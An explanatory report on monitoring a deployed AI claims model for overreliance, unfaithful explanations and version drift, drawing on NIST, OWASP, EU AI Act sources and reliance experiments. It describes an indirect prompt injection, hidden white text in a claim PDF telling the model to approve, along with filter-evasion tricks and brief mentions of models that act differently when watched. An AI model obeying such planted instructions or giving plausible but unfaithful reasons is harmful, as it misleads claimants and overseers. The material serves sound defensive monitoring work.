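# Monitoring deployed AI systems for overreliance, missing explanations and version changes

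## What attack detection does not see in a running AI system

Monitoring a deployed AI system means measuring how it behaves once people use it for real work. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, gives two reasons to keep measuring after release: developers' earlier tests take place mostly under controlled conditions, and a model can answer the same question differently on two occasions. Security is only one of the six kinds of monitoring the paper distinguishes. Even without an attacker, people may accept wrong output, nobody may be able to give the true reason for a decision, or the model may change after someone approved it.

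The model is only one part of a running AI system. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, also count the prompts (the standing instructions that accompany every request), the components that fetch documents for the model, its memory, the tools it can call, the monitoring software and the human operators. If the operators who act on the output are part of the system, their habit of agreeing with it too quickly is also a property of the system, and someone has to be responsible for it.

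Who is responsible depends on each party's role. The provider makes or hosts the model or system, and the deployer uses it in its own work. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, calls them developers and users. This is convenient but slightly imprecise, since the deployer is usually an organisation and the user at the screen is one of its employees. The affected person has a third role, and may never use the system or know that it exists.

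An imaginary insurer rents a large language model from an outside company that runs it on its own servers. Every month the model recommends "approve" or "refuse" for 10,000 claims, and the insurer's claims handlers make the decisions. Auditors who reopen files find that 8% of the recommendations are wrong, or about 800 a month. The model company is the provider, the insurer is the deployer, the handlers are the users and the claimants are the affected persons. (An insurer that builds its own claims tool around a rented model may also be a provider for the part it built.) The 8% measures errors in the model's advice, not in the handlers' decisions. Claimants lose only time if the handlers catch all 800 errors, but 800 claims a month are decided wrongly if they catch none.

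### How runtime attack detection works

Runtime attack detection automatically checks a system's inputs, outputs and actions for attacks or misuse while the system runs. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will later process as part of its task. For example, a claimant might attach a PDF with a line of white text on a white page that instructs the model to approve the claim.

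Software first extracts the text of the PDF, including white text. A classifier, often a small model trained on examples of known attacks, then scores how closely the text resembles those attacks, for example on a scale from 0 to 1. If the score is above a threshold set in advance by the security team, the software blocks the file or alerts a person. Otherwise, the file goes on to the claims model and the log records an ordinary entry. Similar checks can run on the model's answer before a handler sees it.

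Attack detection starts from an idea of who is attacking. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang match defences to types of attacker. For someone who can only send prompts, they list rate limits, output filters and injection detectors. For someone who plants content in PDFs, emails or web pages, they list origin labels, lists of approved sources and filters on retrieved documents. They also warn that attackers get past filters by changing characters, word boundaries or language while keeping the meaning.

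When a model can act as well as write, the check may follow a sequence of events instead of scoring a text. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) describes such a framework for AI agents, which are models that plan and use tools over many steps. One example is a rule for bank transfers. When an agent requests a transfer, the software enters a "pending approval" state. If a manager's approval appears in the event record within 60 seconds, the rule is satisfied. Otherwise, the software registers a violation and passes it to a containment stage with four levels of severity. Wang and colleagues report a high detection rate and few false alarms in tests on 1,000 synthetic scenarios, which is evidence about simulated agents more than about live traffic.

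*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists six responses other than blocking an action: pausing, escalating to a person, narrowing the agent's permissions, modifying the action, deferring it and rolling it back. The design "governs delegated action, not model behavior". That is a serious limit for the insurer, because the claims model has permission to recommend refusal and so stays within its permissions even when it recommends refusing a valid claim.

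A good attack detector would help little with the 800 errors. Suppose 20 of the month's 10,000 files contain hidden instructions, and the detector catches 90% of those while raising a false alarm on 1% of clean files. The security team then receives about 118 alerts, of which 18 are real attacks. That may be quite acceptable for detecting attacks, but if false alarms fall on files at random, only about eight of the 800 wrong recommendations will be in falsely flagged files. An analyst who opens one of those files will look for hidden instructions, find none and close the alert. Lowering the detector's threshold produces more alerts but doesn't make them any better at identifying bad advice.

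### Three failures with no attacker

A customer claims for a burst pipe, which the policy covers. The model misclassifies the burst as a slow leak, which the policy excludes, and recommends refusing the claim. The handler has a long queue, glances at the recommendation and agrees. This is overreliance, which means accepting wrong AI output or giving the AI a task it should not have. The aim is appropriate reliance, where people follow the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong. One common cause of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence or one's own judgment. Overreliance is the behaviour itself, and it can have other causes, such as a shortage of time.

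The log now holds the claim, the recommendation, the handler's name, the decision and the time. It would hold the same entries if a careful handler had checked a correct refusal against the policy. The difference lies in the policy wording, the plumber's report and what the handler read. A more detailed log might hold clues, such as how long the file stayed open, but a handler can keep a file open without reading it. Rao and colleagues report a similar limit in usage monitoring generally, which gives little insight into what users intend or how they perceive the system. They also cite research showing that the correct answers needed for comparison often arrive late, cost a lot or never arrive. At the insurer, the correct answer may surface only if an auditor picks the file or the customer complains, and a customer who believes the refusal letter has no reason to complain.

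Suppose this customer does write back to ask why, and the handler replies with a paragraph copied from the model's output that cites gradual leakage. The paragraph is polite, contains nobody else's personal data and follows no attacker's instruction, so nothing in it would trigger an output filter. But it may be false. The wording of the claim, or some detail in it that should not count, may have determined the recommendation, and the model may have cited leakage afterwards only because refusal letters usually do. A faithful explanation states what actually produced the output, not just something plausible. The explanation gap is the difference between the explanation someone needs or is owed and the one the system can truthfully give. The gap exists whether the insurer sends no reason or a well-written false one. The false reason is worse for the customer in at least one respect, because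 the customer may base an appeal on it.

The European Commission states on its *AI Act* page that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes it hard to judge whether the system has put someone at an unfair disadvantage. A filter that inspects the text of an explanation cannot determine whether it is faithful to how the system reached its decision, because the text would be the same either way. Evidence of faithfulness, if anyone can get it, comes from experiments on the model.

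The last failure can happen without any mistake by the handler. Suppose the provider updates the model overnight. The next morning, the recommendations arrive in the same format, at the same speed and in the same confident tone, but the model now treats some kinds of claim differently. This is version drift, a change in behaviour caused by a change to the model, its settings or its serving software, whether or not anyone announced it. Data drift is a change in the cases a system receives while the system stays the same, as when a storm brings a wave of flood claims. Either can change the monthly refusal rate, so the rate alone does not show which one occurred.

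The number of refusals may not change even when an updated model makes more errors. For example, if the model wrongly refuses 200 more valid claims a month and wrongly approves 200 more invalid ones, the number of refusals stays the same while wrong recommendations rise from 800 to 1,200. Each of the 400 new errors looks like an ordinary recommendation. They become visible only when somebody checks the model's answers against correct ones and compares the result with the baseline measured when the system was approved.

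Some runtime tools check for drift. The framework of Wang and colleagues includes a component that compares an agent's behaviour with a baseline for the same goal, to separate worrying changes from legitimate adaptation. This could work well for an agent that begins to call new tools or revise its plans more often. But the insurer's model takes the same few steps for every claim and only its verdict varies, so the sequence of events would look the same before and after the update. Wang and colleagues exclude "non-sequential issues not captured in event traces" from their scope, and a misread policy clause is a fair example.

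### Where security and governance overlap

These cases make the line between attack detection and other monitoring look cleaner than it is, because several kinds of runtime check have nothing to do with attackers. One compares the model's answer with the documents it received and flags statements that the documents do not support. If the model justifies a refusal with an exclusion that appears nowhere in the customer's policy, this check has a good chance of catching the error before the handler reads it, so an insurer has strong reason to use one. It is not designed to catch errors like the one in the burst-pipe case, where the policy does exclude slow leaks and the model quotes the exclusion correctly but wrongly applies it to this pipe. Even a perfect check of the output could not measure overreliance, because it would count the model's errors without showing whether anyone relied on those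 that got through.

Attackers can exploit a handler's trust in the model. If the detector misses the white type in the PDF and the model recommends approval, the handler is the last defence. A handler who checks the file will probably notice that the damage is implausible, but one who has come to accept recommendations without checking will approve the fraudulent claim. Measuring overreliance therefore helps a security team estimate how much harm an undetected attack would do.

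Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list the insider or operator among their attackers, meaning someone who can reach prompts, model versions or deployment settings and might make unsafe policy changes or tamper with logs. If such a person adds "when in doubt, refuse" to the insurer's prompt without permission, the act is a security event. It also changes the deployed system, so the measurements made at approval no longer describe what is running. Finding out who did it can take weeks, during which the changed prompt may be affecting 10,000 claims a month. The effect on claims is the same if a well-meaning manager made the change and skipped the approval form. An alert about an unexpected prompt change should therefore go both to the security team and to whoever keeps the baseline.

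The security literature also covers problems that no attacker causes. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit or that can be "accidentally triggered", and their security objectives include fairness and accountability, which covers the explainability of a system's actions. On this basis, overreliance and missing explanations could reasonably be called security problems. The label helps little in practice, because the tools that security teams run are mostly tuned to known attacks, and renaming a problem does not give those tools any new evidence.

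"Governance risk" also has no agreed definition. Wang and colleagues use "runtime governance" for live control over what agents do, and Tallam uses it for decisions about delegated authority, so both include under "governance" much of what others would call security. Rao and colleagues describe the whole field's common terminology as "nascent". For a case like the insurer's, it is useful to define a governance risk narrowly, as a risk of a deployed system that can cause harm without an attacker and that an organisation manages by testing, records and oversight. Overreliance, explanation gaps and version drift all fit this definition, although an attacker may still exploit any of them.

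### The EU AI Act in outline

The main law in the European Union is the AI Act of 2024, which places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a machine, or because its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes certain uses in hiring, education and credit scoring. Providers of high-risk systems must, among other things, keep a post-market monitoring system and plan. The 2026 amendments kept this duty, as the law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system. These duties do not apply yet because the EU postponed them in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), whose recitals cite late technical standards and late preparations in the member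 states. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

The insurer's system is probably not high-risk. Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (2026) exclude motor and home insurance from that entry. They also exclude claims management in health insurance, on the ground that checking whether a claim is valid differs from assessing a person's risk or setting a premium. Under the same guidelines, a public authority that used AI to flag applications for sickness benefits for further investigation would be running a high-risk system. The guidelines are a non-binding draft and may change. In the general part,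 *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), the Commission acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The insurer still has rules to follow when an AI system is outside the high-risk class. EIOPA (2025), the EU's insurance authority, has issued an opinion to national supervisors on how existing insurance law applies to AI. According to the AAE (2025), the European association of actuaries, the opinion covers AI systems that the AI Act neither prohibits nor classes as high-risk. The claims model is very likely one of them.

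## Choosing which risks to monitor

The claims model is probably not a high-risk system under the AI Act, so the insurer has to decide largely for itself what to monitor besides attacks. It needs a short list of risks, each with a measurement and a person who will respond to it. A security checklist would leave out the misread burst pipe, and a list of everything that could go wrong would be too long to act on.

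Rao and colleagues distinguish six kinds of monitoring, which are a good source of candidate risks. Functionality monitoring covers whether the system still works as intended. Operational monitoring covers service problems such as outages and slow responses. Human factors monitoring covers how people and the system interact, including overreliance. The other three are security, compliance with laws and internal rules, and large-scale impacts, meaning effects well beyond a single user. The categories overlap. For example, an unannounced model update is a functionality problem, and also a compliance problem if the approval named a specific version. The overlap does no harm at this stage, because the aim is only to avoid missing a risk.

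### Five questions to ask of each risk

The insurer can first sort risks by whether they require an attacker. The security team probably already monitors those that do, such as hidden instructions in a PDF, but there may be no one responsible for monitoring the others.

Risks also differ in whether a single log entry would show the problem. If someone in underwriting asks the claims tool to price a health policy, the text of that request shows the misuse, so a simple automatic rule might catch it. But to find out that the model does worse on claims written in a second language, staff have to compare many checked claims, which takes time every month.

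It also matters who holds the evidence of harm, because that person may have no reason to share it. The provider knows that it changed the model, the handler knows whether she read the plumber's report, and the customer knows that the pipe burst. According to research that Rao and colleagues review, developers, hosts and providers have only partial information, and data protection law or promises to business customers may stop companies from sharing activity logs. The insurer should therefore ask for the information it needs, such as notice of model changes, while negotiating the contract.

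Each measurement needs a baseline and a threshold, and chance variation makes the threshold hard to choose. Suppose auditors reopen 200 randomly chosen files a month. At the baseline error rate of 8%, they will find 16 wrong recommendations on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.08 × 0.92), or about 3.8 files. If the insurer investigates whenever the count reaches 17, it will do so in more than four months out of ten even if the error rate has not changed. A threshold of 24 wrong files, or 12%, gives a false alarm only about one month in thirty, but if the true error rate rises to 12%, the count will stay below the threshold nearly half the time. By reopening more files, the insurer can reduce both false alarms and missed increases.

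Finally, someone has to act on the result. A participant in one of the NIST workshops asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" For version drift, the insurer needs someone with the authority to suspend the recommendations or send one type of claim back to manual handling. An analyst who can only write a report is not enough, because the model goes on making 10,000 recommendations a month while the report circulates.

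### The questions applied to seven risks

The thresholds in this table are examples for the insurer, and another organisation would set its own.

| Risk | Needs an attacker? | Would one log entry show it? | Who holds the evidence of harm? | Baseline and example threshold | Who acts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | No, though a fraudster can exploit it | No. A careful "yes" and a careless one look alike | Auditors who reopen files, and the handlers themselves | Share of wrong recommendations that handlers accept at approval; act on a rise of 5 percentage points | Head of claims |
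| Explanation gap | No | No. A false reason can read as well as a true one | Whoever can run experiments on the model; customers who appeal | Share of sampled reasons that fail testing at approval; act on any clear rise | Owner of the refusal letters |
| Version drift | No, though an insider can cause it | Only if the log records the exact version and the provider changes the label | The provider knows of the change; the insurer has the claims that show its effect | Error rate at approval (8%); act at 12% in the monthly sample | System owner, who can suspend the model |
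| Worse results for some groups | No | No. It takes many checked claims | Auditors, if their files identify the group | Error rate for each group; act if one is 1.5 times the overall rate | Head of claims, with compliance |
| Use beyond the approved purpose | No | Often, if the log keeps the text of requests | Whoever can read the request log | List of approved uses; act on any use outside it | System owner |
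| Staff use of personal AI accounts | No | No. The insurer's log has no entry | Employees, and the companies that run the chatbots | Anonymous survey at approval; act on any report of customer data in a private account | IT security and line managers |
| Outdated records | No, though an insider can exploit them | No. Someone must compare the entry with the approval file | Whoever can see both the live settings and the file | The approval file; act on any mismatch older than five working days | Keeper of the records |

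An overall error rate can hide worse results for some groups. Suppose 500 of the month's 10,000 claims come from people writing in a second language, and the model is wrong on 100 of them (20%). If it is also wrong on 700 of the other 9,500 claims, the overall rate is still 8%. A random sample of 200 files will contain about ten from this group, perhaps two of them wrong. That is far too few to estimate the group's error rate reliably, so the auditors have to sample the group deliberately. They can roughly identify second-language claims from the text, but identifying claimants by disability or ethnicity would mean collecting sensitive data, and Rao and colleagues list privacy among the main barriers to monitoring.

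Using the system beyond its approved purpose can change the insurer's legal position as well as the system's error rate. Annex III of the AI Act lists health insurance pricing as a high-risk use, so if the underwriter's experiment became routine, the insurer might be operating a high-risk system without having decided to.

Employees' use of personal accounts is harder to observe than anything else in the table. A handler who dislikes the official tool may photograph a claim, ask a chatbot on her own phone about it, and type the answer into the file. Participants in the NIST workshops said that not knowing who uses which systems, including on personal devices, is a difficulty for employers. Network records show visits to chatbot sites from company computers but not from phones. An anonymous survey is probably a better source, although some people will understate their use. Using personal accounts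 also distorts the other measurements, because decisions that appear to follow the claims model may partly follow another model that nobody at the insurer has tested.

An outdated record can mislead an auditor. For example, if the approval file still contains the March prompt after someone changed it in June, an auditor who works from the file in September will test a version that is no longer deployed.

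### What practitioners told NIST

*NIST AI 800-4*, which Rao and colleagues published through NIST in March 2026, is mainly about what makes such monitoring difficult. It draws on a literature review and three online workshops held in April and May 2025. The workshops had 33 participants from US federal agencies, 26 invited outsiders, and 157 participants through the NIST AI Consortium, respectively. About 200 outside experts took part in all. The three headcounts add up to 216, but an appendix gives a total of more than 250. The review began with 23 papers and grew to 87 as the researchers followed citations and took suggestions. They then sorted participants' statements and excerpts from the papers into the six categories.

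Human factors accounted for a larger share of the workshop statements than of the literature, while security accounted for a larger share of the literature. Rao and colleagues cautiously suggest that human factors monitoring may be underexplored. If so, the insurer will find fewer ready-made methods for overreliance than for prompt injection. The comparison is rough because the researchers counted individual statements in the workshops but counted papers with at least one relevant excerpt in the literature. One participant who made several statements could therefore add more to the workshop count than a whole paper could add to the literature count. The results are decent evidence of what a few hundred interested people worried about in the spring of 2025, but they don't show how often a claims handler accepts bad advice.

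Many of the paper's "gaps" (neglected areas) and "barriers" (known obstacles) concern monitoring methods. Participants said that they lacked trusted standards for monitoring, and that measures built for one use often don't suit another. They asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and wanted thresholds that would trigger a review. Logs may be scattered over many machines, and some effects appear only after long tracking. On human factors, participants wanted more work on how people change their behaviour as they use a system, and better use of the usage data that organisations already collect. Users tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. The insurer should therefore be wary of using a feedback button as its only measure of overreliance, because a handler who wrongly trusts the model is satisfied with it at the time and may not report a problem.

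Other obstacles are organisational. Monitoring costs money, qualified people are hard to hire, and human reviewers may not keep up when a system spreads quickly. Vendors release new features faster than customers can check them. Companies have little incentive to report incidents, and competition rewards speed. Who should monitor, and how often, is still unsettled. Some of the paper's remaining gaps matter less to this insurer, such as tracking downloadable models after release or detecting models that behave differently when someone is watching.

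Participants also named two traps that apply to choosing risks. The streetlight effect is the tendency to search where data is easy to get. The insurer's dashboard already displays uptime and response time, so these will probably be on the list whether or not they matter to claimants. Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop working once people are under pressure to improve their score on it. If managers reward handlers for overruling the model, handlers will overrule it more often, including when the model is right.

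### From overreliance to misinformation in the OWASP lists

Security practitioners have their own well-known way of choosing risks, the "top ten" lists of software security risks published by the non-profit OWASP (Open Worldwide Application Security Project). For its list on large language models, OWASP (2023) drew on a team of nearly 500 experts, who wrote up 43 possible threats and cut them to ten in several rounds of voting. Overreliance came ninth. Its full entry, *LLM09*, covers people and systems that trust false output without checking it. Two of the entry's four "attack scenarios" have no attacker, including one in which a model plagiarises by accident.

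The next edition dropped overreliance as an entry. OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* covers false output that looks credible, and it treats overreliance as "a related issue" that makes the consequences worse. It still recommends training human reviewers not to rely too much on the model, and one of its examples is a medical chatbot that harms patients and gets its owner sued, with no attacker involved. Even so, the new name draws attention to the model's errors rather than to what people do with them. An insurer that took its list from the 2025 edition might bring the 8% down and never learn how many of the remaining errors its staff accept.

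In 2026 misinformation rose to seventh place, and for the first time OWASP compared its practitioners' vote with a record of incidents. OWASP's announcement (2026) mentions only "thousands of real-world incidents", but the project's co-chair, Steve Wilson, told the security company ReversingLabs that the project had collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 (about 86%) contained enough detail to classify. The security vendor Invicti gives the same figures in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), as does Respan (2026), which sells tools for testing AI. The vote counted for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one quarter, because the project's leaders did not want one noisy year of data to overturn the practitioners' judgment.

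Misinformation was near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record, which Invicti calls the widest gap in the list. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. In *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), Infosecurity Magazine quotes OWASP's explanation that teams fight injection hard, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. This is plausible, and it is a good reason not to relax a working defence just because nothing has happened lately. But the count would be just as low if such attacks were rare, so it can't settle which explanation is true. People who defend systems for a living may also give too much weight to attacks and too little to ordinary wrong answers.

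Invicti mentions only public vulnerability databases as the source of the 7,714 records, while ReversingLabs and Respan also mention a database of harms from AI. Vulnerability databases collect reports of flaws in software, and a handler's habit of agreeing with the model is unlikely to count as such a flaw. The larger the share of records from vulnerability databases, the less useful the total is as evidence about overreliance.

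For the insurer, it makes sense to record staff concern and recorded incidents in separate columns rather than combine them into one score, and to look first at the risks where the two differ. The OWASP list remains useful to the security team, but it is not a complete list of risks to monitor. The full 2026 ranking, as SC Media reports it, has no entry for explanation gaps or ordinary model updates. Its supply chain entry, which includes tampered or substituted model files, is the closest to version drift. Anyone who cites an OWASP entry should include the year, because the codes change. Respan notes that "LLM06" meant excessive agency (a model with more power to act than it needs) in 2025 and unbounded consumption (runaway use of computing resources) in 2026.

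### What incident counts leave out

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) counts cases of overreliance in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. The researchers screened 1,339 incidents from 2015 to 2025 for overreliance. They gave three language models identical instructions to classify whether each incident involved people relying on an AI system without adequate checking, supervision or critical evaluation. An incident counted only if all three models agreed, and one of the researchers checked the models' ratings. Reported cases of overreliance rose as AI came into wider use, and they made up a sustained share of all incidents over the decade.

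The count is probably conservative because all three models had to agree, although two of them came from the same company and may make the same errors. The definition of overreliance includes poor supervision as well as accepting wrong output, and it covers AI systems of every kind. The study is quite persuasive evidence that overreliance is a real and persistent source of harm, but the insurer can't calculate a rate from it because nobody knows how many times people used AI in those years without an incident.

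Incident databases also depend heavily on the news, as a participant in the NIST workshops complained. Lawyers who submit invented court cases are newsworthy in a way that a household wrongly refused payment for a burst pipe usually isn't. The insurer's model makes about 1,600 wrong recommendations in two months, more than all the incidents that Ibrahim and colleagues examined for a decade. Handlers will catch some of these errors, but even if they caught none, the database might well contain nothing about this insurer.

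Harm is hardest to count when it is spread thinly. Rao and colleagues cite research on how a reporting system could capture harm distributed over thousands of people, none of whom can see it in their own case. If the model undervalues water damage by 3%, each customer receives a slightly low payment and has no reason to suspect anything. People may also not know they can report a problem, or may find reporting too much trouble. A claimant who doesn't know a model was involved can't report the problem as an AI incident.

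An empty incident record is therefore a poor reason not to monitor a risk. A better guide is a rough estimate of how much harm the risk could do before anyone noticed. For example, the overnight update raises wrong recommendations from 800 to 1,200 a month. If the insurer audits once a year, it will discover the change after six months on average, by which time the model will have made 2,400 additional errors. With the monthly sample of 200 files and the threshold of 24, it will discover the change after about two months, or 800 additional errors. The insurer can weigh avoiding 1,600 errors against the cost of reopening 2,400 files a year. It has no figures for a similar estimate on personal accounts, so a single anonymous survey is a sensible first step before it decides whether to monitor them permanently.

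## Testing how far people follow wrong AI output

The insurer has chosen to measure overreliance by the share of wrong recommendations that handlers accept. In live work, the right outcome is often known too late to calculate this share, so a test uses old claims whose right outcome the auditors have already settled.

In the standard experiment, a person decides a case alone, sees the AI's advice, and then decides again. Psychologists first used this set-up, called the judge-advisor system, to study how people take advice from each other. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance and found that 20 of them asked for an answer before showing the advice. Without that first answer, researchers can't tell whether a handler who refused a valid claim followed the model or had already misread the policy before seeing the recommendation.

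### A test on 200 old claims

The auditors pick 200 settled claims, 160 where the model's recommendation is right and 40 where it is wrong. At the live error rate of 8%, only 16 would be wrong, which is too few to learn much from, so the auditors add more. The added errors can be mistakes the model really made or planted errors, which are wrong outputs that testers insert on purpose. Handlers decide each claim, see the recommendation and decide again. In this example, no handler changes an answer that matches the recommendation.

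| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Claims | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 110 | The model confirmed a right answer |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 40 | The handler took good advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 10 | The handler rejected good advice |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 12 | The handler resisted bad advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 18 | The handler gave up a right answer |
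| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | The model confirmed a wrong answer |

The simplest measure of reliance is how often people end up with the same answer as the AI:

Agreement fraction = final answers that match the AI ÷ all final answers

Here the agreement rate is 178 ÷ 200, or 0.89. In 120 of those 178 cases, the handler had reached the same answer before seeing the advice, so the high rate does not by itself show heavy reliance. Some agreement is coincidental, since two careful people working independently would also agree on most easy claims.

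Switch fraction leaves out the coincidences by counting only the cases where the first answer and the advice differed:

Switch fraction = answers changed to match the AI ÷ first answers that differed from the AI

The handlers disagreed with the model on 80 claims and switched to its answer on 58, a switch fraction of 0.73. This fraction measures the model's influence but doesn't distinguish good influence from bad. Forty of the switches corrected an error and 18 created one. If 50 had corrected an error and eight had created one, the switch fraction would still be 0.73, but the insurer would be much better off.

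For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

Raees and Papangelis print this fraction upside down in their appendix. If a handler first values some water damage at €2,000, the model's estimate is €3,000 and she settles on €2,750, the weight is 750 ÷ 1,000, or 0.75. The formula doesn't include the true cost of the damage, so it can't show whether she was right to change her estimate. It also ignores direction, so the weight would still be 0.75 if she had moved away from the advice, to €1,250. When her first estimate equals the advice, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined.

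### Measuring good and bad reliance separately

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposed two measures that use a person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer.

Relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice

Relative self-reliance = right first answers kept after wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

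Handlers' first answers were wrong on 50 of the 160 claims where the model was right. They switched to the model's answer on 40 of those, so their relative AI reliance is 0.80. Their first answers were right on 30 of the 40 claims where the model was wrong, and they kept 12 of those answers, so their relative self-reliance is 0.40. They usually accept good advice, but they also give up a correct answer for bad advice more often than not. Both measures leave out the 120 claims where the first answer matched the advice, because it is impossible to tell whether the handler then relied on the AI or on their own judgment.

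That exclusion is reasonable for studying how people respond to advice, but it can mislead an insurer that wants to know how many errors get through. On ten claims, the handler and the model made the same mistake. The model's advice didn't change those answers, but ten customers would still have got a wrong decision that a handler appeared to have confirmed. The same test therefore gives at least three "overreliance rates". When handlers started with the right answer and then saw wrong advice, they gave up their answer on 18 of 30 claims (60%). They accepted 28 of all 40 wrong recommendations, including those ten (70%). A third formula, which Raees and Papangelis list, divides the 18 by all 80 disagreements (22.5%). The insurer has chosen the 70% measure, and its records should include the formula along with the number.

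The test is also imprecise. With 28 acceptances out of 40, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so the insurer's rule of acting on a 5-point rise would mostly pick up chance variation. Each test would need about 670 wrong recommendations for a 5-point rise between two tests to equal two standard errors of the difference. The real number is probably higher, because one credulous handler makes many of the decisions. A small insurer would do better to set a higher threshold, perhaps 20 points, and accept that it will miss smaller changes.

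The result also depends on how much of the advice is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate if the person with the AI scores higher than either would alone. The handlers score 140 out of 200 alone, the model scores 160, and together they reach 162, so their reliance narrowly qualifies as appropriate. But the auditors included a higher share of errors in the test than the model makes in live use. In a live month the model makes 9,200 right recommendations and 800 wrong ones. At the rates in the test, handlers would overrule 575 of the right ones and accept 560 of the wrong ones, making 1,135 wrong decisions. Following the model every time would result in 800.

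Removing the handlers because of this calculation would be rash. People who know they are in a test may be more careful than usual, or more eager to overrule, and people who rarely see an error may stop looking for one. But the calculation is a good reason to measure both kinds of mistake, since an insurer that monitored only overreliance would miss the 575.

### Following too often, or following on the wrong claims

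Schemmer and colleagues' two measures describe what handlers did, but not how well anyone could have done with the same files. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) add that comparison in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They point out a contradiction in how people usually talk about reliance. When people with an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, it seems that they should have followed it more. Yet many of their individual errors are cases where they accepted wrong advice, which suggests that they should have followed it less.

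Guo and colleagues resolve this by comparing people with an imaginary, perfectly rational decision-maker who sees the case, the human's first answer and the AI's advice, and chooses between the two answers. The comparison needs four scores. For the insurer, each score can be the number of right decisions out of 200.

The baseline is 160, the best score from a fixed policy. Always following the model scores 160, and always keeping the first answer scores 140. The benchmark is the best score from choosing case by case. If every file held enough evidence to show which answer was right, the rational decision-maker would score 190, losing only the ten claims where both answers were wrong. The handlers scored 162.

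The fourth score separates the causes of the shortfall. The rational decision-maker would side with the model on 50 of the 80 disagreements, while the handlers did so on 58. By Guo and colleagues' definition they over-rely. To find out what this costs, imagine that the rational decision-maker also had to follow the model exactly 58 times. It would follow the 50 right recommendations and then, because it had no choice, eight wrong ones, for a score of 182. Following too often therefore costs eight claims. The other 20, from 182 down to 162, come from following the model on the wrong claims. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the distance between benchmark and baseline, here 30 claims:

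Reliance loss = (190 − 182) ÷ 30 = 0.27

Discrimination loss = (182 − 162) ÷ 30 = 0.67

The two losses need different remedies. A poster telling handlers to be more sceptical might recover some of the eight claims. It would do little about the 20, because handlers who became indiscriminately sceptical would reject good advice along with bad. To reduce that loss, handlers need help telling good advice from bad, such as the plumber's report next to the recommendation.

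A score of 190 is probably too high, because some old files will not contain enough evidence to decide between the two answers. Guo and colleagues treat such a figure as an upper bound and calculate a lower one by grouping similar cases and learning the best policy for each group. If the files held no useful evidence at all, the best policy would be to side with the model every time, and nobody could over-rely on it. The framework also allows some errors to count for more than others, so an insurer that thinks refusing a valid claim is three times as bad as paying an invalid one can include that in the score.

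Guo and colleagues applied the method to an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. The original researchers had suspected overreliance, and in the reanalysis people did follow the AI more often than was ideal. But this barely lowered their performance, and most of the shortfall came from following the AI on the wrong questions. This is only one experiment with online participants, but it is a reason not to treat every accepted error as a sign of too much trust.

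Asking handlers to commit to an answer before they see the recommendation might change how they treat it, because in their daily work they see it straight away. Fogliato and colleagues compared the two procedures for predictions of whether a defendant would be re-arrested, and found no clear difference in accuracy. Guo and colleagues reanalysed that experiment and are less sure that the groups were alike, because the best achievable scores differed between them. An insurer could easily test whether the order matters by letting half of its handlers see the advice at once.

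### What randomised experiments have found

People sometimes follow AI too little. In the experiment that introduced the two measures, Schemmer and colleagues asked 199 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and arranged for half of the advice to be wrong. Participants who saw the advice without an explanation corrected only 29.6% of their wrong answers after right advice, and kept 71.9% of their right answers after wrong advice. They tended to stick with their own answers, nearly the opposite of what the insurer's handlers did, and the advice did not make them more accurate.

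People seem to follow chatbots more readily. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of thinking for oneself. They ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose intuitive answers are wrong. In the best-known question from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

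In the first experiment, 121 people answered seven such questions alone, and 238 could consult a chatbot if they wished. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give, at random, either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short, confident justification. People consulted it on slightly more than half the questions. When they did, they followed it 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong. People working alone got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right on questions where it was right and 31.5% on questions where it was wrong.

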